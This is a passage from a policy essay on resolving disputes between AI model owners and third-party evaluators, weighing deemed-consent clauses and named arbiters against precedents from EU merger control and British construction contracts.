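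Audits under Illinois SB 315 don't begin until 2028, so no auditor has used the law to overcome a developer's refusal. Any law that requires an audit gives a developer a reason to reach agreement with an auditor, but if the developer can choose which one, an auditor that insists on deeper access may lose the work to one that doesn't.

### When silence counts as consent

The parties could include a deemed-consent clause in their contract, under which a party that doesn't answer within, say, five days counts as having approved. This would stop an owner from blocking a test by doing nothing, but an owner could still stall by sending another question on the fifth day.

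Deemed consent would also mostly take effect when nobody had read the code, because the most likely reasons for five days of silence are a holiday, an illness or a message sent to the wrong person. A dishonest researcher could submit a script that leaks data just before a holiday and wait. The enclave would also need a clock that no party could move forward.

EU merger control has a similar rule. If the Commission misses its deadline, normally 25 working days for a first review, the merger counts as approved. The review period starts only when the companies have filed complete information, so they often spend weeks or months discussing drafts with the Commission beforehand. A deadline for approving evaluation code could likewise shift the delay to an earlier stage, where the parties argue about whether the submission is complete.

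The risk is smaller when a party knows exactly what its silence would allow. Some research contracts give a sponsor 30 or 60 days to comment on a paper, after which the researchers may publish. An evaluator and an owner could use the same rule for a finished report. For code, they could limit deemed consent to repeats of a script that both have already approved, though this would be close to a standing approval.

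### A named arbiter

An arbiter could help when the parties have answered each other and still disagree. Under British construction contracts, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must comply unless a court or arbitrator later decides otherwise. This keeps building work moving, and the risk of a wrong decision is tolerable because an overpaid builder can return the money. But if an adjudicator's mistake caused a model's weights to leak, the owner could not undo the leak.

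The parties could limit the arbiter to deciding whether the owner had a genuine security reason to refuse the run, without the power to order it. If the owner had no such reason, the evaluator could publish that finding. The owner would keep control of its weights, but it could no longer pass off a refusal meant to avoid embarrassment as a security precaution. If the owner didn't respond, the request could also go to the arbiter rather than being treated as approved. With five days for the owner and five for the arbiter, an evaluator with a 14-day window would have a decision by day 10 instead of on launch day, though only four days would remain for testing.

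The arbiter would need to be able to read the code, independent of both sides and available at short notice. Few people could meet these conditions, and appointing one would give another person access to the parties' secret code. The parties would also need to choose the arbiter before any dispute arose. Otherwise, a party that wanted to stall could spend the two weeks arguing about whom to appoint.

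Neither Trask and colleagues' account of the 2024 pilot nor their paper on the 2026 pilots mentions an arbiter or a deadline for approval. In both procedures, a party's failure to respond counts as a refusal.
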